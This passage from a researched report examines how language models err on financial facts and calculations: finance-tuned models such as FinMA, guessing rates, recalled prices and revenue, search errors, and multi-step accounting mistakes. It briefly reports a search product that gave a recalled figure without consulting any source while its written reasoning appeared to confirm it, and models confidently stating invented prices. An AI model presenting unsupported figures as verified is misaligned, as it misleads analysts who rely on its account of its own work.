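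"At least 10%" is a loose summary of results that range from 0% to more than 90%. The figure also comes from 2023 models, so it is not a reliable estimate for current ones.

### A finance-tuned model that knew less

FinMA-7B is a version of LLaMA-1-7B further trained on instructions for five financial tasks, including question answering. In Kang and Liu's tests, it scored lower than LLaMA-1-7B even after this training, on acronyms (30.4% against 40.5%), tickers (7.4% against 14.3%) and terms (25.6% against 46.3%).

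Kang and Liu suggest that training on several narrow tasks weakened FinMA's general ability to follow instructions and adapt to new tasks. This is plausible, but LLaMA-1-7B was a plain text predictor with no training in following instructions, so it had little of that ability to lose. Kang and Liu also gave FinMA the prompt template from its own training, so the two models may have received different wording, which could explain some of the gap.

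Alternatively, the new training may have overwritten facts that the base model had learned. Runs with five solved acronyms in the prompt offer some evidence on this. If FinMA had retained the facts and merely misinterpreted the task, the examples should have helped it more than they helped the base model, but FinMA gained 6.1 points and LLaMA-1-7B gained 13.8. This counts against the simplest version of Kang and Liu's explanation. It does not rule out the broader version, because a model that has become worse at adapting to new tasks would also benefit less from examples.

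Reading FinMA's wrong answers would probably show why it failed. One-word labels or replies to some other question would suggest confusion about the task, while well-formed but wrong company names would suggest missing facts. But Kang and Liu print sample answers from GPT-4 and the Llama 2 models, and none from FinMA.

*FinBen* (2024), a broad set of financial tests, supports a third explanation, that FinMA had become good at a few kinds of task and little else. It reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its reported items that are correct. FinMA scored 0.88 on judging whether a financial sentence is positive or negative, ahead of GPT-4's 0.78. On picking out named entities, such as companies, it scored 0.69 on one dataset and 0.00 on another, where GPT-4 scored 0.77. A model that had lost the ability to recognize entities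 would probably fail on both. But Llama 2 70B, a general model ten times larger, scored only 0.07 on the second dataset, so some of these low scores may reflect answers in the wrong format.

### Later comparisons of specialized and general models

Liu later helped organize a contest on financial regulation that included a similar test. *A Report on Financial Regulations Challenge at COLING 2025* (Wang, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes nine tasks, one of which asked for the full names behind regulatory acronyms and 200 New York Stock Exchange tickers. GPT-4o scored 37.8%, Mistral Large 2 scored 22.3%, and Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 23.2%.

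These scores are much lower than GPT-4's in 2023, but they don't show that models got worse, because the acronyms came from specialized sources such as the European rules on derivatives, and Wang and colleagues combine acronyms and tickers into one score. They found that every model did poorly on abbreviations, including those of software licenses, but well on questions that call for an explanation.

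The Uniandes team's contest entry allows a cleaner comparison than most because it started from Llama 3.1-8B, which the organizers also tested unchanged. The team trained the model further on financial and regulatory documents, then tuned it on all nine tasks. Its abbreviation score rose from 23.2% to 27.5%, the opposite of what happened with FinMA. That is about 19 more correct answers out of roughly 440, so chance could explain part of the gain. But the model's weighted score over the nine tasks fell from 53.6% to 43.9%. The largest drop, from 43.5% to 4.3%, was in giving web links to regulations.

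Finance training can therefore teach a model more abbreviations, at least if the training covers them, but make it worse at other work. Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the tasks on company filings, where the tuned model got better at explaining terms but worse at calculation.

More recent comparisons also tend to favor general models:

- *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Two finance-tuned models, Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1-7B, scored substantially below the general Qwen3-8B, which had an F1 of 40%. The researchers conclude that the base model largely sets the ceiling. Since they set the tuned models against newer general ones here, the result is better evidence for choosing a recent model than for the view that finance training does harm.
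- *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on medical material. The medical version did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist words.
- *SeedBench* (2025) found the same pattern in seed science, where specialized models of 7 and 13 billion parameters did worse than general ones. Its researchers suspect, as Kang and Liu did, that the extra training had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions.

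The medical study gives the fullest explanation of the loss, because its researchers examined the components inside the models. They found that the extra training had put too much weight on the components that respond to jargon, so the model used its existing knowledge badly. They found no sign that the training had reorganized that knowledge. If the same thing happened to FinMA, the lost acronyms were still stored in the model. This is a guess, because FinMA has a different base model and had a different kind of training.

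The loss of instruction-following is not inevitable either. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) trained several base models to work with tables, then tested them on a standard instruction-following benchmark. Models built on Mistral dropped by more than 20 points, while those built on Phi scored slightly higher than their base. Two teams could therefore give different base models similar finance training and reach opposite conclusions about whether it works.

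Specialized training has a better record in search. An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a retrieval program can find passages with similar meanings. *FinMTEB* (2025) reports that a finance-adapted embedding model averaged 0.677 across the paper's tests, compared with 0.648 for the general model it was adapted from. The gain is small, but because an embedding model writes no text, its errors can only lead to the wrong passage being retrieved, not to an invented answer from the model itself.

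Finance-tuned models also invented more in the results from Li and Liu and from *Fin-RATE*. Together with the evidence above, these results give little reason to expect a model to produce fewer factual hallucinations because it is labelled a finance model. Most of the comparisons involve small open models, though, so they are weaker evidence of what a large developer could achieve with careful training.

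### What examples, decoding and retrieval changed

Kang and Liu tried three ways of improving scores on these tasks. Llama 2 13B chat's results are typical, except that examples improved its ticker scores more than usual.

| Method | Acronyms | Tickers | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 75.0% | 12.2% | 66.7% |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 76.1% | 23.7% | 68.0% |
| DoLa decoding | 62.4% | 13.7% | 67.5% |
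| Retrieval from Wikipedia | 93.4% | 68.5% | 90.7% |

Solved examples helped the plain models most on acronyms, by 7.2 points for the 7B model and 4.4 for the 13B model, while the chat versions gained at most 2.3. Kang and Liu infer that the examples mainly teach the question-and-answer format, which the chat models had already learned. The ticker examples may have lowered the scores, because three of the six were British companies such as Loungers Plc, while every symbol in the test came from a US exchange.

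DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) changes how a language model picks each token. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and DoLa reads predictions from earlier layers as well as the last one. It favors tokens whose probability rises between the earlier and later layers, on the assumption that the later ones hold more factual knowledge. After "ZVIA stands for", for example, the early layers might favor any common company name. If the later layers shift toward "Zevia", DoLa amplifies the shift.

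DoLa lowered acronym scores for all four Llama 2 models, by 8.6 to 15.5 points. Ticker scores barely changed, and term scores rose by 0.7 to 11 points. Kang and Liu explain that DoLa can only bring out knowledge the model already has. That explains the flat ticker scores but not the drop in acronym scores, because the same models got many of the acronyms right with ordinary decoding. Kang and Liu reused the layer settings of DoLa's inventors, which may not suit very short answers.

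Retrieval made by far the largest difference. With Wikipedia passages in the prompt, the four models scored between 86.6% and 93.4% on acronyms, and even the weakest scored higher than GPT-4 without retrieval. Model size also mattered much less with retrieval. The 7B chat model scored within three points of the 13B chat model on acronyms and slightly higher on tickers.

These gains overstate the benefit of retrieval, however, because the acronyms came from a Wikipedia list and FactScore checked the explanations against Wikipedia pages. For those two tasks, retrieval from Wikipedia could put the reference text into the prompt, so the test mainly required finding and copying it. Even then, about 9% of the statements in the best model's explanations lacked support.

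The tickers came from a separate list, so their results better indicate how well retrieval works with documents that were not assembled around the questions. The 7B chat model had the best score, 69.3%, which means it still got about three in ten answers wrong. A simpler solution for tickers is to use a tool call to look up the symbol in the exchange's current list. That would also have caught the outdated answer about PERF.

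Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) point out in *AA-Omniscience* that a model must understand the acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. If a trader asks about the TIF on an order, meaning time in force, and the model takes it to mean tax increment financing, it will search for documents about city budgets and may give a well-sourced answer about the wrong term.

### How often leading models guess now

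No one seems to have published a rerun of Kang and Liu's three tests on the leading models of late 2026. The best current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a general test of factual knowledge by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not financial error rates. The test's original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including business, law and health. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a number.

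The design avoids several problems in the 2023 tests. An automated agent removes or rewrites ambiguous questions, which should catch cases like TIF. A language model grades the answers, so a different spelling of a company's name won't necessarily be marked wrong. The models have no search or other tools, and they are prompted to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

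Artificial Analysis reports what it calls a hallucination rate, which is really a rate of guessing:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that a model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, rather than in half of all cases.

| Model | Guessing rate | Published |
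|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The OpenAI and Claude models ran at their maximum effort setting, and the Gemini models ran at the high setting.

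A model that guesses less can also know less. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones to get a net score. Combined with its guessing rate, that implies Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong, compared with about 5% wrong for Carbon. Carbon's record looks better for a research note that nobody will check line by line, but Opus's additional correct answers are more useful to an analyst who verifies everything.

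Rates have come down since 2025, though not steadily. Jackson and colleagues measured 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4, which both answered 39% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 therefore gave a false answer to almost half of all questions. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two years are not strictly comparable. The rate went back up by nine points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

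Developers' hallucination rates can differ widely from those of other evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to give the best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50%. OpenAI's and Artificial Analysis's figures can both be correct, but readers need the denominators to interpret them. A rate over all answers to ordinary requests will be far lower than a rate over only the hard questions that a model failed to answer correctly.

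Guessing rates can also be calculated from Kang and Liu's results. GPT-4 failed to name 47.8% of the tickers correctly, including 5.5% for which it gave a wrong name, so its guessing rate was about 12%. GPT-3.5's was about 9%. Both rates are lower than those of most 2026 models in the table, even though Kang and Liu's sample prompts included no option to decline. On acronyms, GPT-4's guessing rate would be 100% because no refusals were recorded.

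Within a single study, the same model could guess rarely on one kind of abbreviation and always on another. A general rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore weak evidence of how often it would invent a company name for an unfamiliar ticker. A firm that depends on such answers can easily measure this by switching off the lookup tool, asking the model to name the companies behind a few hundred ticker symbols from the firm's own holdings, and counting wrong names and refusals separately.

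## Error rates on stock prices and other dated figures

A company usually keeps its ticker for years, but its share price changes throughout the trading day. US exchanges open on about 250 days a year, and a price table records at least an opening, high, low and closing price for each day. That makes roughly 1,000 figures per stock per year, or 5 million for 5,000 stocks. Few of them appear in a sentence. A news story may report that Apple closed at a record, but hardly anyone writes about a small company's lowest price on an ordinary Wednesday. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts implies that a model should get many such figures wrong.

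A nearly correct stock price is not useful. A reader can still understand "initial public offer" to mean "initial public offering", but a price of $12.31 is wrong if the stock traded at $12.13. Prices on neighboring days help a model guess the rough level, which tends to make a wrong price look plausible.

### The 2023 price test

For their third task, Kang and Liu picked 70 tickers at random and asked the models for each stock's highest and lowest price on May 23, June 22, July 22 and August 22, 2022, a total of 560 questions. They chose dates before September 2022, when Llama 2's training data end, so the models could in principle have seen the prices. But the dates fall in the last few months of those data, which left little time for the prices to be repeated on the web.

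| Model | Valid answers | Mean absolute error | Whole dollars right | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3% | $6,357.60 | 2.0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 100% | $6,380.50 | 2.7% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, example prices in prompt | 90.2% | $489.30 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B chat, example prices in prompt | 100% | $234.50 | 3.4% | 0% |

The mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's price and the true one. A few extreme answers can greatly increase this average, so a figure above $6,000 does not mean that a typical answer was thousands of dollars out. If 559 of the chat model's answers were each $20 off and the last one was off by $3.56 million, the mean would be about $6,380. Kang and Liu don't report the median, which would have shown the typical error.

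The runs with example prices suggest that extreme answers caused the large mean errors. With the same questions and true prices, the mean error fell by 92% for the plain model and 96% for the chat model. The number of answers with the right whole dollars rose only from about 15 to about 19 for the chat model. All eight example prices came from a single stock, QS, and lay between $8.81 and $12.13. They indicated the rough size of an answer but gave no other stock's price. A model that answers "about $10" to every question will match a few stocks by luck.

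Some of the numbers counted as prices may not have been prices. When the plain model was asked to complete a sentence about the highest price of CC on May 23, it wrote "1. nobody knows what will happen in the future". A program that takes the first number it finds would record that as $1. The chat version replied in a full sentence that the price was $149.99, with no sign that it was guessing.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined all 560 questions, so the study gives no price error rate for either.

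### Asking for a lookup instead of a price

In another version of the task, the model had to write a tool call. The prompt named a function, `get_stock_price_on_date`, and explained its three inputs: the ticker, the date, and the price type, which could be "highest" or "lowest". Then came a question, such as the highest price of CC on September 22, 2023. The correct response was:

`get_stock_price_on_date('CC', '2023-09-22', 'highest')`

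The prompt already contains every part of that line, so the model only has to copy the parts into the right places. It doesn't need to remember any price, which is why models that had never got a price right could write the line correctly.

| Model | Valid calls, no example | Correct | Valid calls, one example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 89.8% | 91.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
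| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The "correct" columns must cover valid calls only, because the plain Llama model could not have got 76.4% of all questions right when only 47.5% of its calls were valid. Counting every question, the plain model succeeded on about 36% and the chat model on about 82%. With one example, they reached 97.4% and 99.8%, so both improved even on the stricter count.

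But Kang and Liu scored the text of the call to the data service by comparing it with a list of expected strings. They did not score the price the service would return or the sentence a model would write about it.

### What can go wrong after a correct call

The questions in this test supplied the ticker. An analyst is more likely to type a company's name, and the model then has to find the ticker, a task close to the one the Llama models did badly on. Even a correctly copied ticker can return another company's price if the exchange has reassigned it. If the company has left the exchange, as Perfumania had, the call may return nothing, and the model may guess the price.

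Stock splits cause larger errors. In a four-for-one split, each share becomes four shares worth a quarter as much. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial search, includes a question about Apple's split of August 31, 2020. Apple had closed at $499.23 on the previous trading day and opened at $127.58 after the split. Without adjusting for the split, those prices show a fall of 74%. Dividing the earlier price by four gives $124.81, so the stock rose by 2.2%.

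Both $499.23 and $124.81 are therefore defensible answers to "What was Apple's closing price on August 28, 2020?" Many databases show only the adjusted figure, and the function in Kang and Liu's test has no input for choosing between them. Hu and colleagues ask only for unadjusted prices because databases calculate adjusted ones in different ways.

All four dates in Kang and Liu's test were trading days, so it could not show what happens when someone asks for a price on a day the market is closed, such as July 4. A data service might return an error, an empty result or the previous session's price. The model can report the previous session's price if it gives the correct date, but presenting it as the July 4 price is a factual hallucination.

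Finally, a system may reuse a figure it saved earlier. In *LiveSearch*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such figures go out of date. They stored each question with a small program that fetches the current answer from a professional data service, and ran the programs for September 14, 15 and 16, 2026. Of 109 questions on shares, funds, indices and interest rates, 76 had answers that changed during the three days. The previous day's answer was wrong for 66 questions on September 15 and 68 on September 16, even though the marking allowed small differences.

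An old figure can still be current. On all three days in September, one program returned a Chinese deposit rate of 1.30% dated January 15, which was still the latest rate. A rule that rejects any figure more than a day old would have rejected this correct answer. The system has to account for how often each kind of figure changes.

### Company revenue from memory

Annual revenue should be easier to recall than a daily price, because each company has one figure per year, and annual reports, news stories and databases all repeat it. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test than Kang and Liu, with 197,011 questions about 17,621 companies listed in the United States between 1980 and 2022. They asked each model for a company's revenue in a given financial year, without documents or search. They counted a figure less than 10% from the true one as right,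 any other figure as a hallucination, and a reply without a figure as neither.

Llama-3-70B, a large open model from Meta, got 54.17% of companies right for 2017 but only 6.32% for 1995. The SEC's online archive of company filings dates from about 1995, so the web has far more text about later years. The mix of listed companies also changed over the period, but Shah and colleagues found the same trend among 430 companies that were public in all 43 years. Accuracy dipped for 2021 and 2022. Shah and colleagues don't explain the dip, but the newest figures may not yet have appeared online often enough when developers collected the training data.

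Results also depended heavily on company size. Among companies in the same year, a tenfold increase in market value multiplied Llama-3-70B's odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of not being right) by about 2.7. But it also multiplied the odds of a hallucination by about 1.2.

Both can rise because the model declines to answer less often. Suppose that, for a small company, it gives the right revenue 20% of the time, a wrong figure 30% of the time, and no figure otherwise. Applying the two multipliers, it would give a right figure 41% of the time and a wrong one 34% of the time for a company ten times larger. Although wrong figures become more frequent, they fall from 60% to about 46% of the figures the model gives. A remembered figure about a large company is therefore more reliable than one about a small company, but neither is reliable enough to use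 unchecked.

The 10% allowance makes these scores generous. If revenue grew from $100 million to $105 million, a model could answer $109 million and $96 million, and both answers would count as correct. Growth calculated from those answers would be a 12% fall instead of a 5% rise. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis for GPT-4o with allowances of 5% and 20% and found the same patterns by year and size.

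The researchers also tested more expensive models on a sample of 8,600 questions. GPT-4.5 got about as many right as GPT-4o but hallucinated less for the most recent years. FinMA, the finance-tuned model that had done badly on acronyms, nearly always returned either no text or a number without a unit, so they dropped it from the rest of the study.

Some OpenAI models refused to give stock prices in 2023, but later versions often gave revenue figures. Shah and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen GPT answers about 2010, and 85 contained a revenue figure. The developer may have changed the models' behavior between versions, or the models may have learned to decline questions about prices in particular.

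All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates are out of date. But there is no obvious reason for the pattern to disappear, since there will always be less text about small companies and distant years.

### Searching for current figures

In practice, an analyst would let the model search. Hu and colleagues tested 21 models and products in August 2025 on 635 questions written by financial experts. The easiest type of question asked for a current figure, such as IBM's latest closing price. The second type asked for one historical figure, such as Starbucks' total assets on September 27, 2020. The third required several historical figures, for example to find the S&P 500's best month since 2010. The table gives results for the questions on markets outside Greater China.

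| Type of question | Best model without search | GPT-5-Thinking with search | Grok 4 with search | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current figure | 0% | 76.9% | 87.3% | 100% |
| One historical figure | 23.5% | 67.2% | 68.1% | 73.3% |
| Several historical figures | 13.1% | 47.6% | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Without search, all seven models scored zero on current figures. They did a little better on historical ones, where memory can sometimes help. The experts typically took a minute or two to find a current figure and got every one right. They missed about a quarter of the single historical figures, which makes a model's score of 68% on those seem less alarming.

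A product with a search tool may still answer from memory. One such product had to find how much cash Apple used in investing activities in its 2021 financial year. It recalled a figure of $144,266 million and gave it as the answer without opening any source. Apple's accounts show $14,545 million. The written reasoning appeared to confirm the recalled figure, so a reader could have spotted the problem only from the empty list of sources.

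A direct connection to market data helped more than ordinary web search, at least for current figures. On questions about these, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.3% on its own website and 69.2% on YuanBao, a Tencent product that gives it a financial data plugin. On questions that needed several historical figures, both versions scored about 14%. It makes sense that a price feed would help most with prices, but the products may differ in other ways, so the plugin may not explain the whole difference.

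The scores for current figures are also less precise than they look. A language model marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 91.5% of those about current figures, compared with about 97% of those about historical ones. For exchange rates, it accepted any value within the day's range or a margin around it.

*LiveSearch* provides more recent results, from October 2026. Six models with ordinary web search and no professional data feed had to match the current answer from the data service:

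| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.2% |
| Step 5 Preview | 74.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.9% |

These scores are lower than Grok 4's 87.3% from a year earlier, but search did not necessarily get worse, because Wang and colleagues deliberately included obscure stocks and removed the kinds of question that every model had answered correctly in a trial run. In a separate pilot, all 11 models solved 41 of the 86 questions. The error rate for the closing price of a well-known company is probably well below a quarter. The ranking also means little, because a six-point spread could easily occur by chance on a test of around 110 questions, the number available on a typical day.

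The causes of the errors are more informative. The models usually ran several searches and compared two or three pages, but found figures that did not quite match the question:

- For adjusted prices of Hong Kong stocks, they copied a figure from a website that used a different method of adjustment.
- For a rarely traded stock, the "latest session" meant the last day on which anyone traded it, but the models reported a more recent day with no trades.
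- For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some took 1.247% from a website that collects data from elsewhere, when the official figure was 1.2439%.
- For the total value of a US stock's trading in a day, they multiplied the number of shares traded by the closing price instead of finding the reported value.

The last shortcut can come very close to the reported value. Applied to Walmart's figures for August 27, 2025, which Hu and colleagues print in an example, it gives $1,241.9 million, against a reported $1,241.1 million. The gap would be wider on a day when the price moved sharply, because most trades would have taken place at other prices.

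Some of these errors are arguably not hallucinations. An answer that gives 1.247% and names the website is correct about what the website shows, although the analyst still has the wrong number. The answer would be a factual hallucination if it presented 1.247% as the official yield.

A correct answer on one day is also weak evidence that a model will answer correctly on the next. Wang and colleagues compared three models' answers to the same 85 questions on September 14 and 16. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 57 right on each date, but on the 16th it missed 11 questions it had answered correctly on the 14th and got 11 right that it had missed. On the 29 questions whose correct answer was the same on both dates, the three models lost six, three and five correct answers and gained none. These were single runs, so ordinary variation in what the models searched for may explain much of this. A firm that tests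 such a system only once before relying on it would not see that variation.

Longer search tasks leave more room for error. *FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 model configurations on 123 tasks written by finance experts, and awarded points separately for finding the right sources, extracting the right figures and producing the answer. One task is to find the share of US social media advertising revenue in 2025 that went to Meta's business in the United States and Canada. This requires four quarterly figures from Meta and one from an industry report, and the correct answer is 72.45%.

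Claude Opus 5 earned the largest share of points, 87.59%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of tasks completely right, 71.54%, so every system had at least one fault in more than a quarter of its tasks. Every system also scored lower on calculating and writing the answer than on extracting the figures.

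## Logical errors in ratios, reporting periods and formulas

A model given the right figures can still combine them incorrectly. Suppose a company reports revenue of 100 for the first quarter and 220 for the first half of the year. The half-year figure includes the first quarter, so second-quarter revenue was 120, up 20% from the first quarter. A model that compares 220 with 100 will report growth of 120%. Both figures match the accounts and the arithmetic is correct, but the model has compared a six-month period with a three-month one.

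### How correct figures lead to a wrong answer

Analysts often work with cumulative figures. Chinese interim income statements give totals since January, and American companies file no separate report for the fourth quarter, so analysts have to calculate that quarter's results by subtracting the nine-month figures from the full-year figures.

Calculating a growth rate for a single quarter takes several such subtractions. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that had to calculate the year-on-year growth in Zhongzhou Special Materials' gross profit for the third quarter of 2022. The calculation uses revenue and costs for the first six and first nine months of both years, eight figures in all. The correct answer was 58.49%, but the model gave 202.25%.

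Tong and colleagues say that the model divided by the previous year's nine-month profit instead of its third-quarter profit. That can't explain why the model's growth rate was too high, because a larger denominator would have lowered it. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 202.25% as the correct growth in the company's operating profit for the same quarter, so the model probably used the right periods but reported growth in operating profit instead of the profit measure it was asked for.

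Sometimes the figures supplied are not enough to answer the question. Another question asks how fast Deshi Shares' operating cash flow grew in the fourth quarter of 2023 but supplies only the annual report. Cash flow for the whole year rose from 4.6 million yuan to 105.9 million, or by about 2,200%, and a model that confuses the two periods will report that figure. Fourth-quarter growth can't be calculated without the nine-month figures, so the only valid reply is that the information is insufficient.

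Models also confuse balances with flows. A balance, such as total assets, describes a single date, while a flow, such as revenue, builds up over a period. Suppose quarterly revenue is 100, and customers owe the company 40 at the start of the quarter and 60 at the end. The average balance is 50, so the company collects that balance twice a quarter, or about every 45 days. A model that divides a 360-day year by this quarterly turnover of two gets 180 days.

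A less obvious error can arise because balance sheets show the current balance beside the one from the start of the year. When a model was asked to calculate the year-on-year growth of Tongdahai's net assets partway through a year, it used the start-of-year balance instead of the balance on the same date a year earlier. It reported a fall of 3.25% when the true fall was 4.22%.

Choosing which items belong in a measure takes accounting knowledge. Invested capital includes interest-bearing debt but not ordinary unpaid bills. Fute Technology had notes payable of 215 million yuan, which Chinese analysts usually treat as unpaid bills, although in the United States notes payable are often interest-bearing loans. Counting them as debt would overstate Fute's invested capital by about 19%. In another case, the model had to add a company's investment income to its gains and losses from changes in value.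 It used only the line with "value change" in its name, so it reported a loss of 0.25 million yuan instead of a gain of 2.89 million.

Scale errors are simpler. In one case, a small model had to express working capital in units of 10,000 yuan, but it moved the decimal point one place too far and gave −1,936.82 instead of −19,368.16.

Legitimately negative figures can lead to errors. If a company earns more interest than it pays, its accounts show a negative financial expense, and a model that drops the minus sign counts that income as a cost. The usual growth formula also gives the wrong sign when the earlier figure is a loss. If profit goes from −10 to 5, the formula gives −150%, although profit rose. Tong and colleagues divide by the absolute value of the earlier figure, which gives +150%.

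### Restoring hidden figures in annual reports

*FAITH* measures how often models make such errors with real filings. Its researchers took sentences from the section of S&P 500 annual reports in which managers discuss the results, and hid one figure at a time. The model had to restore the figure from the report's tables and the neighboring sentences. The researchers sorted the figures into four levels:

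- Lookup: copy one cell from a table.
- Comparative: combine values of one measure, such as revenue in two years.
- Bivariate: combine two measures, such as profit and revenue.
- Multivariate: combine three or more measures or carry out a sequence of calculations.

The main set has 2,406 figures from 453 companies. A pilot set has 300 figures from nine companies, and only eight of those figures are multivariate. The table gives the percentage of figures that each model restored correctly, with the number of figures in brackets.

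| Model | All | Lookup (1,606) | Comparative (635) | Bivariate (135) | Multivariate (10) | Multivariate, pilot (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 73.9 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 40.0 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
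| Qwen-3-8B | 30.6 | 27.1 | 35.7 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that leading models get 10 to 20% of multi-step calculations wrong. They base that range on ten figures, of which Gemini got one wrong and Claude got two wrong. In the pilot, Gemini got two of eight figures wrong and Claude got five wrong. Across both sets, Gemini's error rate was 17% and Claude's was 39%, but 18 figures are too few to establish either rate.

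Claude scored 95.6% on all the figures together and restored eight of the ten multivariate figures in the main set. Five open models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters restored none of those ten. *FinVerBench* (2026), a later paper on finding errors in finished statements, wrongly reports that top models fell from 95.6% on simple lookups to near 0% on multivariate calculations, attributing the open models' failure to the top models.

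The scores by level also leave out the hardest figures. The four levels add up to 2,386 figures, 20 short of the total. The researchers assigned levels in the main set by asking the models that had restored a figure what kind of reasoning they had used, so a figure that defeated every model had no level. Gemini's overall score fits this, since it works out at 91.9% only if Gemini missed all 20. If ten of them were multivariate, its score at that level would be 45% instead of 90%. (Claude's scores by level imply about 92% overall, so at least one of its printed scores must be wrong.)

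Accuracy didn't always fall as the calculations became harder. In the main set, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-8B did better on bivariate figures than on lookups. Scale errors may explain this, because many looked-up figures are amounts in millions, while ratios often have no scale. The researchers found that correcting scale errors alone would raise Llama's accuracy from 37.0% to 57.7%.

In one of the study's examples, GPT-4.1 and Claude had to work out how much a property fund paid for 90% of a venture that bought the Mohawk Commons shopping center for $62.1 million. Both took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, but the fund had paid $20.2 million because a mortgage covered most of the price. A table in the report gave the parent company's share of the mortgage as $7.2 million and its ownership share as 18.1%. Dividing $7.2 million by 18.1% gives a mortgage of about $39.8 million.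 That leaves about $22.3 million for the owners to pay, and the fund's 90% of that is about $20.1 million.

Only Gemini used this method. It made a small rounding error, taking the mortgage as $39.7 million, which happened to bring its answer to exactly $20.2 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude multiplied correctly, but their answers were off by $35.7 million.

### Full statements, with and without the formula

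The models in *FAITH* date from 2025 or earlier. Tong and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 with FinIndices, a benchmark built from the complete financial statements of Chinese listed companies. Three experts checked the 640 questions in its final test. Of these, 483 require one value and 157 require a table of several measures, often over several periods. A table earns a point only if every value in it is right.

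Each model answered the questions twice, once with the formula for each measure in the prompt and once without it. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Model | One value, formula given | One value, no formula | Table, formulas given | Table, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.61 | 64.90 | 70.70 | 38.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.46 | 65.79 | 65.61 | 38.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.29 | 60.91 | 66.88 | 34.18 |
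| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.53 | 58.18 | 72.82 | 33.97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.20 | 52.74 | 48.20 | 22.72 |
| DianJin-R1-32B (finance-tuned) | 41.29 | 32.39 | 11.41 | 5.33 |

Tong and most of the other researchers work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and competes with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The results do not obviously favor Alibaba, since Qwen3.7-Max lost more points than Gemini when the formulas were missing.

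Without formulas, Gemini got 51 fewer tables right, and 35 of those were for questions that combine balances with flows. It did equally well with and without formulas on the 17 tables that combine several periods with accounting definitions. So subtracting one period from another was less of a problem for Gemini than knowing, for example, that return on assets uses an average balance.

The fall from 70.70% to 38.22% is real, but it exaggerates how many individual values were wrong, because one wrong value fails the whole table. An average table has 7.75 values. If each were right or wrong independently, the two scores would correspond to about 96% and 88% of values being correct. These figures are rough because errors in a table tend to occur together. All-or-nothing scoring still makes sense for a table that goes straight to a client. However, the scoring rule only checks whether each required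 value appears somewhere in the output, so a table with the right values under the wrong years would pass.

Models may also lose some points because they use different conventions. The benchmark's formulas count 360 days in a year, and its return on assets uses average assets. A model that used 365 days or year-end assets would fail, even if its answer showed the method clearly.

The answer key also contains errors, at least among the questions that the experts did not check. Gemini got only 34.50% of tables right on those questions with the formulas, about half its score on the checked set, and faulty answers are a likely reason. One of the paper's worked examples adds three kinds of expense at Dongtian Micro. The amounts total 3,918.49 in units of 10,000 yuan, but the stated answer is 3,606.24, after an adjustment that the paper doesn't specify, so a model that followed the formula would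 be marked wrong.

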